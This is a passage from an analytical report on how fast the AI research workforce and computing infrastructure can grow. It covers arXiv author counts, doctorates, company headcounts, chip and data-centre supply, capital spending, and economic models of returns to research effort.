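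Future counts may be harder to compare with these. Since January 2026, arXiv has approved new contributors automatically only if they have an institutional email address and have already been an author on an arXiv paper in the relevant area. Others need a personal endorsement. A fall in the number of new authors after 2025 could therefore result from this rule.

### Where the new authors came from

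Li and colleagues matched names to external publication records and found that about three-quarters of the people who first posted a computer science paper on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had published before. The largest group had already published in computer science, so they were new to arXiv but not to the field.

Between 2010 and 2024, the yearly number of new arXiv authors with earlier computer science publications rose 6.9-fold. The number who had published only in other fields rose 19.9-fold, and the number of apparent beginners, who had no earlier publications, rose 20.9-fold.

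There were 26,104 newcomers from other fields in 2024. About 40% had published mainly in the life sciences and medicine, 35% in engineering, 8% in physics and astronomy, and 3% in mathematics. Physicists and mathematicians, the usual examples of people who switch to AI, together made up only about 3,000 of the newcomers.

Many of the 26,104 probably did not change careers. A radiologist who supplies scans and medical advice for a paper on image recognition becomes a computer science author but keeps working as a radiologist. The count includes such people along with physicists who have moved to machine learning for good, so it is an upper limit on how many people who publish on arXiv changed fields that year.

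Whether newcomers stay is easier to measure. Among people who published their first computer science paper between 2010 and 2022, 71% of those with an established co-author published again within three years, compared with 52% of those on teams of only newcomers. In the third year itself, 41% of the first group and 28% of the second published a paper.

This fits the idea that a field's existing specialists limit how many new ones it can train. More than nine in ten of these newcomers started out with an established co-author. But the comparison doesn't prove that the co-author made them stay. A doctoral student usually publishes with a supervisor and has several more years of research ahead anyway, whereas a team of newcomers may be undergraduates finishing a course project. People who stop publishing may also still be doing research, particularly at a company that keeps its results secret.

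### Doctorates

A doctorate is better evidence than a single paper that someone can do research independently. The main source of data on doctorates in North America is the Taulbee Survey, in which the Computing Research Association asks university departments how many they have awarded in each specialty. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of AI statistics, draws on the survey.

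According to the AI Index 2021, AI's share of new computer science doctorates rose from 14.2% in 2010 to about 23% in 2019. With a constant total of computer science doctorates, the number in AI would have grown by about 5.5% a year, but the total rose slowly, so the actual rate was somewhat higher. Like Kaiser's rates for physics, this is the growth rate of new doctorates per year, but it is much closer to the supervision model's doctoral example than to its conversion example.

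These years included the first boom in deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Neural networks began winning image recognition contests in 2012, and companies soon competed for the few people who understood them. Over the same decade, the share of new AI doctorates who took jobs in industry rose from 44% to about 65%. Higher demand seems to have affected where graduates worked more than how many there were.

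These figures hardly reflect the response to the current boom yet. A student who applied for a doctorate because of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could have started in autumn 2023 and would finish in 2028 after five years. Such students may already appear among arXiv authors, because most publish before they graduate. This is one reason author counts rise in a boom years before doctorate counts do.

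Counting doctorates also misses a large part of the workforce. AI companies hire many engineers without doctorates, and the Taulbee Survey leaves out universities in Europe and Asia. The supply within the United States depends heavily on migration. In 2019, international students earned almost two-thirds of new AI doctorates in North America. The AI Index 2026 reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen steeply since 2017. This could slow the growth of American laboratories, but people who stay in China, India or Europe can still do AI research there.

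### Company staff

Companies train the most capable AI systems, so growth in their staff is more relevant to forecasts. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Zeki left out managers, interns, sales staff and other non-technical employees.

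Zeki found that research and engineering hiring across the sector had grown by 23% a year since 2022. The number of people in these roles grew by about 27% a year at Google DeepMind, 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. The sector figure measures hiring and the company figures measure headcount, so they are not strictly comparable. But if hiring keeps growing by 23% a year and a fixed share of staff leaves each year, headcount growth eventually settles at 23% too, so 23% is a reasonable rough guide to headcount growth across the sector.

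Anthropic's own figures support the high estimate. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to its filing for a stock market listing, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. That is growth of 169% a year, or a doubling every 0.7 years, the same rate as the Radiation Laboratory during the war.

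As at the Radiation Laboratory, the total includes people who do no research. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that the technical share of staff fell from 61% to 56% in a year, citing a report from the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the company. With total growth of 169%, this means technical staff grew by about 147% a year, very close to Zeki's 152%. The two sources may define technical work differently, but they were compiled separately.

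The records for OpenAI are patchier. Epoch AI collects staff counts from company statements and press reports, and in 2025 its data implied growth of about 70% a year at OpenAI and 200% at Anthropic. These counts aim to include all permanent staff, so they should not match Zeki's exactly. Companies also publish them irregularly, so Epoch AI has sometimes filled gaps by assuming that staff numbers kept growing at the rate of the previous six months. StartupTalky's *OpenAI's 8,000 Hiring Plan in 2026*, a weaker source, reports that OpenAI has about 4,500 employees and plans to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. The OpenAI figures are all compatible with its staff roughly doubling each year, or growing somewhat more slowly.

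Job advertisements suggest that only a small share of this hiring is for research. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in early March 2026. Over the previous year, the share of sales and related roles, including engineers who help customers use AI, rose from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

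If OpenAI's planned 3,500 new employees followed the same pattern, only about 245 would be in research. This estimate is rough because one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, and some engineers outside the research category also help to train models. Still, counting all 3,500 as new AI researchers would be a large overestimate.

### Why one company can outgrow the field

A small company can grow very quickly by taking a modest share of a large sector's recruits. Suppose the 20,900 people in Zeki's data increase by 23% in a year, which adds about 4,800. A company that starts with 1,000 of the original group can grow by 150% if it hires 1,500 of the newcomers. The other companies still grow by about 17% on average, and nobody has moved between companies.

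Many people do move between AI companies. Of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so at least 60% of these departures added nobody to the field. Others left to found companies such as Ineffable Intelligence and Reflection AI. If these start-ups are not among Zeki's ten companies, the count omits their founders even though they still do AI research.

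Zeki also found that in 2025 Anthropic gained 22 people for each one who left, while OpenAI gained 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found a much smaller gap between companies. Its 2025 ratios, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war*, were 2.68 for Anthropic, 2.18 for OpenAI, 2.07 for Meta and 1.17 for Google as a whole.

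The two firms rank the companies the same way, but their figures for Anthropic can't describe the same staff. At SignalFire's ratio of 2.68 arrivals per departure, a group could grow by 152% in a year only if departures equalled about 90% of its starting size. SignalFire's own data rule this out, since 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. At Zeki's ratio of 22, departures equal about 7% of the starting staff, which is much more plausible. SignalFire looked at engineers more broadly, which may explain part of the difference.

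Fast growth also gets harder as a company gets larger. Headcounts in The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public* show Anthropic growing from 85 people to 300 during 2023. It then roughly tripled in 2024 and has since grown at an annual rate of 169%. That is still very fast, but it cannot last long. Anthropic has about 3,000 technical staff if 56% of its 5,300 employees are technical. If that number grew 152% a year, in just over two years Anthropic would have more technical staff than all ten companies in Zeki's data have now.

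Some methods that help one company grow would not work if every company used them. The Anthropic Institute reports that junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires, partly because its AI system Claude now does much of the work it used to give beginners. A company can hire few beginners as long as it can recruit experienced people from elsewhere. If every company did this, fewer beginners would get the practice they need to become specialists, and companies would be competing for a group that had stopped growing.

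### Whether AI's growth is unusual

AI has grown much faster than mathematics and physics as a whole. Those are old disciplines with both rising and declining specialties, so young specialties are a fairer comparison. In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Scientific Fields*, Singh, Barme and colleagues (2022) studied how young specialties develop, using about 1.5 million arXiv papers from 175 research fields in physics, mathematics, computer science, biology and finance.

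They found that the fields followed a common pattern. The number of papers rises steeply, reaches a peak and then declines more gradually. A curve called the Gumbel distribution describes this path with two parameters, the date of the peak and a time scale b that sets how quickly everything happens. If the peak is s years away, the curve implies this continuous growth rate:

growth rate = (e^(s/b) − 1) / b

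Growth is fastest at the beginning and falls steadily to zero at the peak. Rapid growth is therefore normal for a young field, and the current growth rate alone doesn't show how long the growth will last. For example, if a field's papers are increasing by 34% a year (the long-run growth rate for AI authors), the peak is about 4.5 years away when b is 5 years and almost 14 years away when b is 10 years.

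But AI is larger than most of these fields. Its eight categories supplied about 70% of the growth in arXiv computer science papers between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, and a field that large has fewer outsiders left to attract. AI also contains many specialties that can grow and shrink separately. Research on expert systems shrank after the 1980s, and research on neural networks later grew, so AI as a whole could keep growing while several of its specialties peak and decline.

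Singh and colleagues also found that small teams with varied backgrounds tend to start fields, while large specialised teams dominate the later stages. The growth in the size of AI teams is only weak evidence that AI is close to its peak, because it partly reflects a general change in how scientists work. AI teams on arXiv grew by 87% between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, and physics teams grew by 55% over the same period.

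### The people who train frontier models

Experienced people supplied more of AI's recent growth than new PhD graduates did. Most new arXiv authors had published before, the number of doctorates grew slowly in the 2010s, and students attracted by ChatGPT have not had time to finish. At the fastest-growing companies, hiring from competitors and from other technical work accounted for most of the remaining growth. More authors now have no earlier publications, which suggests that training is catching up, but many of them are students who will need several more years.

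None of these measures counts only the people who know how to train the most capable models. Author counts include hundreds of thousands of people who have never worked on one, and they miss company researchers who don't publish. Google DeepMind has made the second problem worse by tightening its publication rules. Nolan cites a Financial Times report from April 2025 that it delays some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI by six months. Under such rules, a company might double its research staff without any increase in its number of published authors.

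Zeki's 20,900 people are a closer match, but they work on everything from robotics to protein structure. In the past year, only 19% of the people who left Google DeepMind and 16% of those who joined specialised in large language models and systems that combine text with images or sound. If the same shares applied to all ten companies, between 3,300 and 4,000 people would have that specialty, about 1% of the number who posted a computer science paper on arXiv in 2025. This is a rough guess, because people who change jobs at one company may not be typical of the sector.

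The teams behind individual systems are even smaller. Meta's 2023 paper on its Llama model had 14 authors, and TechRepublic reports that only three of them were still at the company in 2025. DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold2, which predicts the structure of proteins, had 29 authors, and 13 have since left. When such people move to other companies, they can train new colleagues there, so the number of capable teams can grow faster than the number of experienced people. But their new colleagues have to work on a very large training project to learn how to run one, and only a few companies have enough computing power for such projects.

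## How fast computing infrastructure can be built

AI companies have added computing power much faster than they have added researchers. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. The computing power used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. In Zeki's data, hiring of researchers and engineers at ten AI companies grew by 23% a year.

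Better chips explain part of this growth. A dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year, so spending on chips must be growing by about 68% a year (2.5 / 1.49). That is still very fast, but slower than in 2023, when the computing power of new chips grew about sixfold.

### From chip factory to usable computing time

An AI chip starts as a silicon wafer, a thin disc on which a factory prints many processors at once. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes these logic wafers for the leading AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor. TSMC then joins the processors and memory in a step called advanced packaging. Other companies build the finished chips into servers and install them in data centres, which need cooling equipment and a lot of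 electricity.

| Step | Typical lead time |
|---|---|
| Build a new chip or memory factory | Several years |
| Turn finished parts into AI chips and sell them | Weeks or months |
| Install the chips after the sale | Weeks to several months |
| Fit out a data-centre building once it has a roof | About 5 months |
| Build a data centre up to 1 gigawatt (GW) | About 2 years (range 1 to 3.6) |
| Build a power plant of more than 3 GW | About 5 years |

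A gigawatt is somewhat more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Most of these times are Epoch AI estimates, and some are rough. The five months for fitting out a building is the default it assumes when it has no better evidence. Installation has become faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, needed about three months for installation in May 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year.

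Even a working data centre delivers less than its rated computing power, because chips wait for data and machines fail. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) assumes that a large training run gets 40% of its chips' theoretical computing power.

### Which step limits growth now

The input in shortest supply limits output. It may not be the one that takes longest to produce, because companies may have started on that one early enough. If manufacturers have enough logic for 10 million chips, packaging for 9 million and memory for 8 million, they can finish only 8 million chips, and more packaging won't help.

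The scarcest part has changed several times. Packaging capacity limited production in late 2024 and early 2025, but TSMC has since expanded it. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a forecast that the packaging shortfall would narrow from about 20% at the start of 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* concludes that memory and advanced logic, especially wafers from TSMC's N3 process, now limit growth.

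TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave a similar account in an earnings call quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. He said a cloud company had told him that it began planning its power supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's chips were now the bottleneck. Cloud companies want TSMC to build more factories, so they have a reason to emphasise chips. Still, if they plan power that far ahead, the electricity available in the early 2030s depends partly on decisions they are making now.

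Data-centre construction can also cause delays. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft spent less than analysts expected in the third quarter of 2026, partly because other companies delivered data-centre capacity late. The evidence as a whole suggests that chips limit the world's total computing capacity, while power and construction delay particular sites.

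AI chip production can also grow by taking over capacity used for other products, much as a research field can grow by drawing researchers from other fields. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic production in 2025. In principle, they could get up to eight times as many wafers by outbidding makers of phones and other computers, although much less may be available on TSMC's N3 process. The same four companies already used more than 90% of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, so the supply of both has to expand.

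Memory companies can make more HBM by converting ordinary production lines, but a wafer of HBM takes up as much factory capacity as three wafers of standard server memory, according to Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain*. Once companies have converted the lines they can spare, further growth depends on how fast they can build new factories.

### The largest data centres

Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to track 99 AI data centres. These are the five largest in operation on its list from late November 2026. IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling. Computing power is in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it.

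| Data centre | Owner | IT power | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

The exact order is uncertain because about one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

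The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Current plans imply slower growth. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, which would mean a doubling time of about ten months from Colossus 2's current size. Another company could still announce a larger site, but it would have little time to finish building by then.

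Some large sites have also taken longer to build than expected. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* listed Colossus 2 as reaching 1 GW of total power, including cooling, in February 2026, after 12 months of construction. In April the site had half the computing power it would have in August, which implies about 0.7 GW of total power. It probably passed 1 GW between those months, after 14 to 18 months of construction. Prometheus was due to reach 1 GW in May, but in late November it was still slightly below that, assuming Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling. These delays are modest for such large projects, but assuming that every announced date will be met makes a forecast too optimistic.

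### Spending in 2026 and 2027

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon's share is about $220 billion, Alphabet's $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft's $170 billion and Meta's $135 billion to $145 billion. In the third quarter the four companies spent 84% more than a year earlier. Most of this money goes to AI, but the totals also include warehouses and ordinary cloud computing.

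The companies expect to spend more in 2027 but have given few figures. Fitzgerald thinks the four of them will likely spend $1 trillion. Bank of America estimates $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. SpaceX, which owns Colossus 2, plans to increase its investment from $88 billion to $278 billion, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

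A rise from $730 billion to $1 trillion would be 37%, about half this year's pace. If each dollar bought 49% more computing power, new computing power would grow about twofold (1.37 × 1.49) instead of 2.5-fold. Bank of America's figure, if it covers the same companies, would imply growth of about 2.4-fold. So spending can set a record in 2027 even as the growth of computing power slows.

Part of the money goes to higher prices, just as part of it went to higher pay when governments expanded research budgets. Meta attributed one increase in its 2026 spending forecast partly to more expensive components, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. Memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

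The companies now depend more on outside money. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash than they took in. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that 52% of fund managers surveyed in November expected at least one of the large data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months. But a stop as sudden as the one at the NIH would be difficult. Alphabet alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases and $152 billion of leases and other obligations, according to Fitzgerald.

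### A national project by the end of 2027

In a July 2025 article for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho estimated that a US national project like those behind the atomic bomb and the Moon landing could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP (arithmetic operations) by the end of 2027. The run would be about 500 times larger than any at the time and 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's.

In their scenario, the government combines the computing power of private companies and spends as much as the great crash programmes did at their peaks. The Manhattan Project's peak was 0.4% of national output, or $122 billion a year today. NASA's peak during Apollo was 0.8%, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho use the Apollo figure for three years:

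FLOP = 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2

The first 0.8 is the share of the money that buys hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with 30% more performance per dollar each year. An H100 provides 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second per dollar of its price, and 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds. The 0.4 is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieves, and the 2 accounts for using less precise numbers, which doubles the speed. The result is 1.2 × 10^29 operations.

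Berg and Ho also extrapolated Nvidia's sales. They found that the United States could have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, which they calculate could do about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. Their headline figure lies between the two results.

Later events support the assumptions about money and chips. Investment in AI infrastructure reached 1.4% of American output in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is well above Apollo's peak, and it happened without a national project. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expected the total to roughly triple in 2026. If half of those chips are in the United States, the country will have 27 million a year earlier than Berg and Ho needed.

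Their power estimate looks much weaker. They calculate that 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 GW, less than the 8.8 GW of newly planned gas power due in 2027. But they seem to assume that a chip working at 40% of its theoretical speed draws only 40% of its maximum power. Without that reduction, the estimate would be about 18 GW. AI data centres typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, which suggests the chips would need 11 to 15 GW.

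Meta's plans for its Hyperion site lead to a similar figure. The site will need about 440 watts of IT power per H100 equivalent, so 27 million of them would need about 12 GW before cooling. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks will have 2.3 GW when Microsoft finishes it in 2028, so a national project would have to spread the run over many sites. The 99 sites on Epoch AI's list have a total of 15.7 GW, and the project would need most of that or a similar amount of new capacity.

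The formula also includes a full third year of purchases, but equipment bought in the second half of 2027 would mostly arrive too late. A 100-day run that ends in December 2027 has to start in September, and the chips have to be installed before then. Leaving out those six months of purchases lowers the result by about a fifth.

Berg and Ho acknowledge that developers usually test their methods on a series of smaller runs first, which takes time. GPT-4.5, for example, took more time and human effort than OpenAI expected. A government could buy chips for a run 500 times larger than any before it and still lack people who know how to make the run work.

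Combining computing power is the hardest assumption to test. The chips still belong to competing companies, which use many of them to serve customers. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would let training runs reach a given scale about a year sooner, and that the full project would make it about two years sooner. The gain may now be smaller, because if training runs keep growing fivefold a year from Grok 3, the largest model when they wrote, companies would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP around the end of 2028 without the project.

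### How leading laboratories outgrow the total supply

Training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips because leading AI laboratories still use only part of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of it at the end of 2025. The five laboratories with the most, including those at Google and Meta, together probably had less than half. The rest went to uses such as recommending videos, choosing advertisements and running smaller companies' models. The estimate is tentative because Google and Meta don't disclose how they divide their chips.

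A laboratory can therefore grow by taking a larger share of existing computing power, just as a company can hire researchers from its rivals. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The deal gives Anthropic more computing power but adds nothing to the world total. This competition has probably contributed to a roughly 30% rise in the hourly price of AI chips during 2026.

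Epoch AI illustrates how long this can last. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple what they have each year, while the total triples. After t years their share is:

share = 20% × (4/3)^t

The share doubles in about 2.5 years and reaches 80% in just under five years. If Google, Meta and xAI grow as quickly, the share can't keep growing at this rate for as long.

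After that, the leading laboratories' computing power can grow only as fast as the industry's total. For them to keep quadrupling it each year, the whole industry's annual production of computing power would have to quadruple too. If each dollar buys 49% more computing power every year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $7 trillion in 2029, or more than 6% of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI considers this sort of growth feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy.

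Progress could continue after that point. Data centres would keep adding chips even with flat spending, newer chips would be better, and researchers could find ways to use them more efficiently. But a forecaster who extends today's fivefold growth in training compute far into the 2030s assumes either an enormous economic boom or a supply of unused chips that will no longer exist.

### Computing power per researcher

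The growth rates for computing and people are far apart.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for the largest training runs | 5-fold | 5 months |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2023 to 2025 | About 4-fold | 6 months |
| World's AI computing power, 2025 | About 3-fold | 8 months |
| OpenAI's researchers and engineers | 1.97-fold | 1 year |
| Research and engineering hiring at ten AI companies | 1.23-fold | 3.3 years |

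If the number of researchers grows as fast as hiring, 23% a year, the world's AI computing power per researcher rises about 2.4-fold a year (3 / 1.23). If it grows as fast as the number of AI authors on arXiv, 34% a year, the rise is 2.2-fold. Even at OpenAI, where staff numbers nearly double each year, computing power per researcher has roughly doubled.

Computing power and researchers can both be scarce at once. Companies are paying more for each hour of chip time even as they acquire more chips, so they clearly still want more than they can get. They also pay experienced researchers very well. We can't tell from the ratio of computing power to researchers which would speed up progress more, because that depends partly on how well computing power can replace researchers.

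Most researchers can also use much less computing power at any one time than the average. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and 100,000 chips, an average of 1,000 each. If 60,000 chips serve customers and 25,000 train the next model, only 15,000 are left for experiments. If a realistic experiment needs 5,000 chips for a week, the laboratory can run three at a time, and each researcher gets one turn every 33 weeks. Hiring another 100 researchers without adding chips would double the wait.

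Experiments may also need to grow as models do. If a useful test has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run, the computing power it needs rises fivefold a year. Computing power per researcher rises only about 2.4-fold, so each researcher can run about half as many such tests each year as the year before. Researchers can avoid this problem when small experiments predict how large models behave. Otherwise, waits to run experiments can grow even as computing power per researcher rises.

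### A second shortage of specialists

The people who build this infrastructure are specialists too, and AI researchers can't easily take over their work. If spending on AI chips and buildings grows by 68% a year and the skilled labour required per dollar stays the same, the workforce has to double every 1.3 years, slightly faster than in the supervision model's conversion example.

General construction workers can move between projects quickly, as they did at Hanford and Oak Ridge. High-voltage electricians and power engineers take much longer to train. Suppose half of the high-voltage electricians in a region each supervise one apprentice for four years, 60% of apprentices stay in the trade, and 4% of electricians leave each year. The supervision model then gives growth of 3.5% a year (0.5 × 1 × 0.6 / 4 − 0.04), which would double the number of electricians in about 20 years.

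AI companies can avoid this limit for a while by hiring from other industries. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, and 30 GW is only about 5% of the country's generating capacity. Companies can therefore hire many electricians and engineers away from other work, though wages will rise and other projects will lose workers. Companies can also choose equipment that is quicker to install. xAI powered Colossus 2 partly with gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

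Chip-making equipment offers fewer ways around the problem. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced factories need to print the finest patterns on a wafer. According to a forum post on SemiWiki, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, suggested in a March 2026 interview that these machines would be the next bottleneck. An AI company can outbid other customers for the chips that existing machines produce, but ASML and its suppliers can't build many more machines until they train people in a trade that almost nobody else practises.

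## Whether more researchers bring faster progress

How much a field's new researchers speed up its progress depends on how well people can work in parallel and on how soon a field uses up its easy discoveries. Economists usually combine the two in a formula based on a 1995 paper by Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = c × L^a × A^(−b)

A is the level a technology has reached, such as the number of transistors on a chip, L is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent a describes how well researchers can work in parallel. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, there is a parallelisation penalty, because people duplicate work, wait for one another or spend time coordinating. The exponent b describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, the growth rate with a fixed number of researchers halves each time the technology's level doubles.

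### What happens when a field triples its workforce

If a is 0.5 and a field triples its research effort overnight, progress becomes about 1.73 times as fast (3^0.5). The gain then fades because the field reaches the harder problems sooner. If b is 1 and the workforce stays at its new size, progress returns to its old speed once the technology is 1.73 times better.

Most fields keep growing, though. The technology's growth rate can stay constant only if L^a rises as fast as A^b, so in the long run:

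growth rate of A = (a / b) × growth rate of L

With the same exponents and a workforce that grows at a continuous rate of 20% a year, the technology improves by 10% a year. The table shows what happens if that workforce triples overnight and then keeps growing by 20% a year.

| Years after the tripling | Growth of the technology | Lead over the same field without the tripling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.3% a year | None |
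| 5 | 13.4% a year | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 11.8% a year | 3.8 years |
| 20 | 10.6% a year | 4.9 years |
| Long run | 10% a year | 5.5 years |

The lead approaches 5.5 years because a workforce growing by 20% a year would have tripled in that time anyway (ln 3 / 0.2). This limit is the same for any positive a and b. In this model, a burst of hiring can bring a technology forward by at most the time the field would otherwise have taken to hire those people, and by much less in the first decade.

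Steady growth in the workforce therefore sustains progress without accelerating it. A lasting acceleration requires faster growth in research effort or a change in *a* or *b*. A better way of dividing up the work could raise *a*, and a discovery that opens up a new set of easy problems could lower *b* for a while. Growth in the number of computer science authors on arXiv has recently slowed, which under this formula would eventually slow progress unless something else made up for it.

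The ratio a / b, which economists call the returns to research effort and write as r, determines long-run growth. Two fields with the same r can still respond very differently to sudden hiring, because the initial jump depends only on a. If AI systems do the research, progress adds to L, so r = 1 also becomes an important threshold.

### Eighteen times as many chip researchers

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They compared the growth of technologies with the number of people working on them in several industries, in individual companies and in the American economy as a whole. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of highly educated workers, so that higher salaries would not be counted as more researchers. Dividing each technology's growth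 rate by this number gave research productivity.

*Innovation gets (mostly) harder* describes Moore's Law, in its original sense, as a doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher's contribution to the growth rate has fallen by about 94%.

But chips also show very high returns to research effort. The 18-fold rise in researchers over about 43 years is growth of 6.7% a year, while a doubling of transistors per chip every two years is growth of 35% a year, so r is about 5. The number of transistors on a chip rose roughly three-million-fold over those years. Ideas were getting harder to find, but slowly enough that a much smaller proportional increase in researchers kept progress going.

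Returns to research look much lower across the whole economy. American productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27, close to the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues found with a more detailed method. "Ideas are getting harder to find" can therefore describe fields whose returns differ almost twentyfold, so a forecaster needs to know which of them AI resembles.

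### What counts as an idea

These results depend on measuring progress in percentages, so that a doubling from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 counts as much as one from 2 billion to 4 billion. If progress were measured by the number of transistors added, each chip researcher would appear to have become more than 100,000 times as productive. Percentages are the natural unit for studying economic growth, and they also suit AI if systems improve by similar steps each time their developers double the computing power. But they are not necessarily the right unit for measuring ideas.

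The level of productivity is also hard to measure. Economists can't observe it directly, so they calculate it from the growth that labour and capital don't explain. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives the example of China after 1978, where one study found productivity growth of 3.6% a year and another found almost none, largely because they used different figures for economic output.

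Deciding which researchers to count can be just as hard. Erdil and colleagues quote Bloom and his co-authors, who had to drop the falling price of artificial light as a case. Generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to the fall, and Bloom's team could not construct a series that included all the relevant research.

Erdil and colleagues also re-tested the data on the American economy and could not rule out that a is zero, which would mean that adding researchers made no difference (p = 0.13). This reflects weak data more than it suggests that researchers are useless. Productivity and the number of researchers rose together so closely that 67 years of data contain about as much information on a and b separately as three independent observations would. Their ratio, r, is easier to estimate, and comes out at 0.25 (standard error 0.06) if we assume that researchers do help.

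The same problem affects how we interpret falling research productivity. The estimate of 0.32 assumes that a is 1, so it attributes the whole decline to ideas getting harder to find. If a were 0.5, the same r would imply a b half as large, and researchers getting in one another's way would explain much of the decline. Long-run growth would be the same in both cases, but a sudden wave of hiring would speed up progress less if a were 0.5.

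### Coordination and duplication

Earlier statistical studies usually put *a*, the exponent on research effort, below 1. A review in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates from 0.10 to 0.85, many of them based on patents. Tripling research effort makes progress only 1.1 times as fast under the lowest estimate and 2.5 times as fast under the highest.

One reason for the penalty is that newcomers take up their colleagues' time. In the 1960s, Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, which fell behind schedule even as IBM added programmers. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a rule that engineers call Brooks's law. Experienced staff have to stop work to train the newcomers, and there are more people to keep informed. A team of n people contains n(n − 1) / 2 pairs,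 so tripling a team from 10 people to 30 increases the number of possible conversations between pairs almost tenfold, from 45 to 435.

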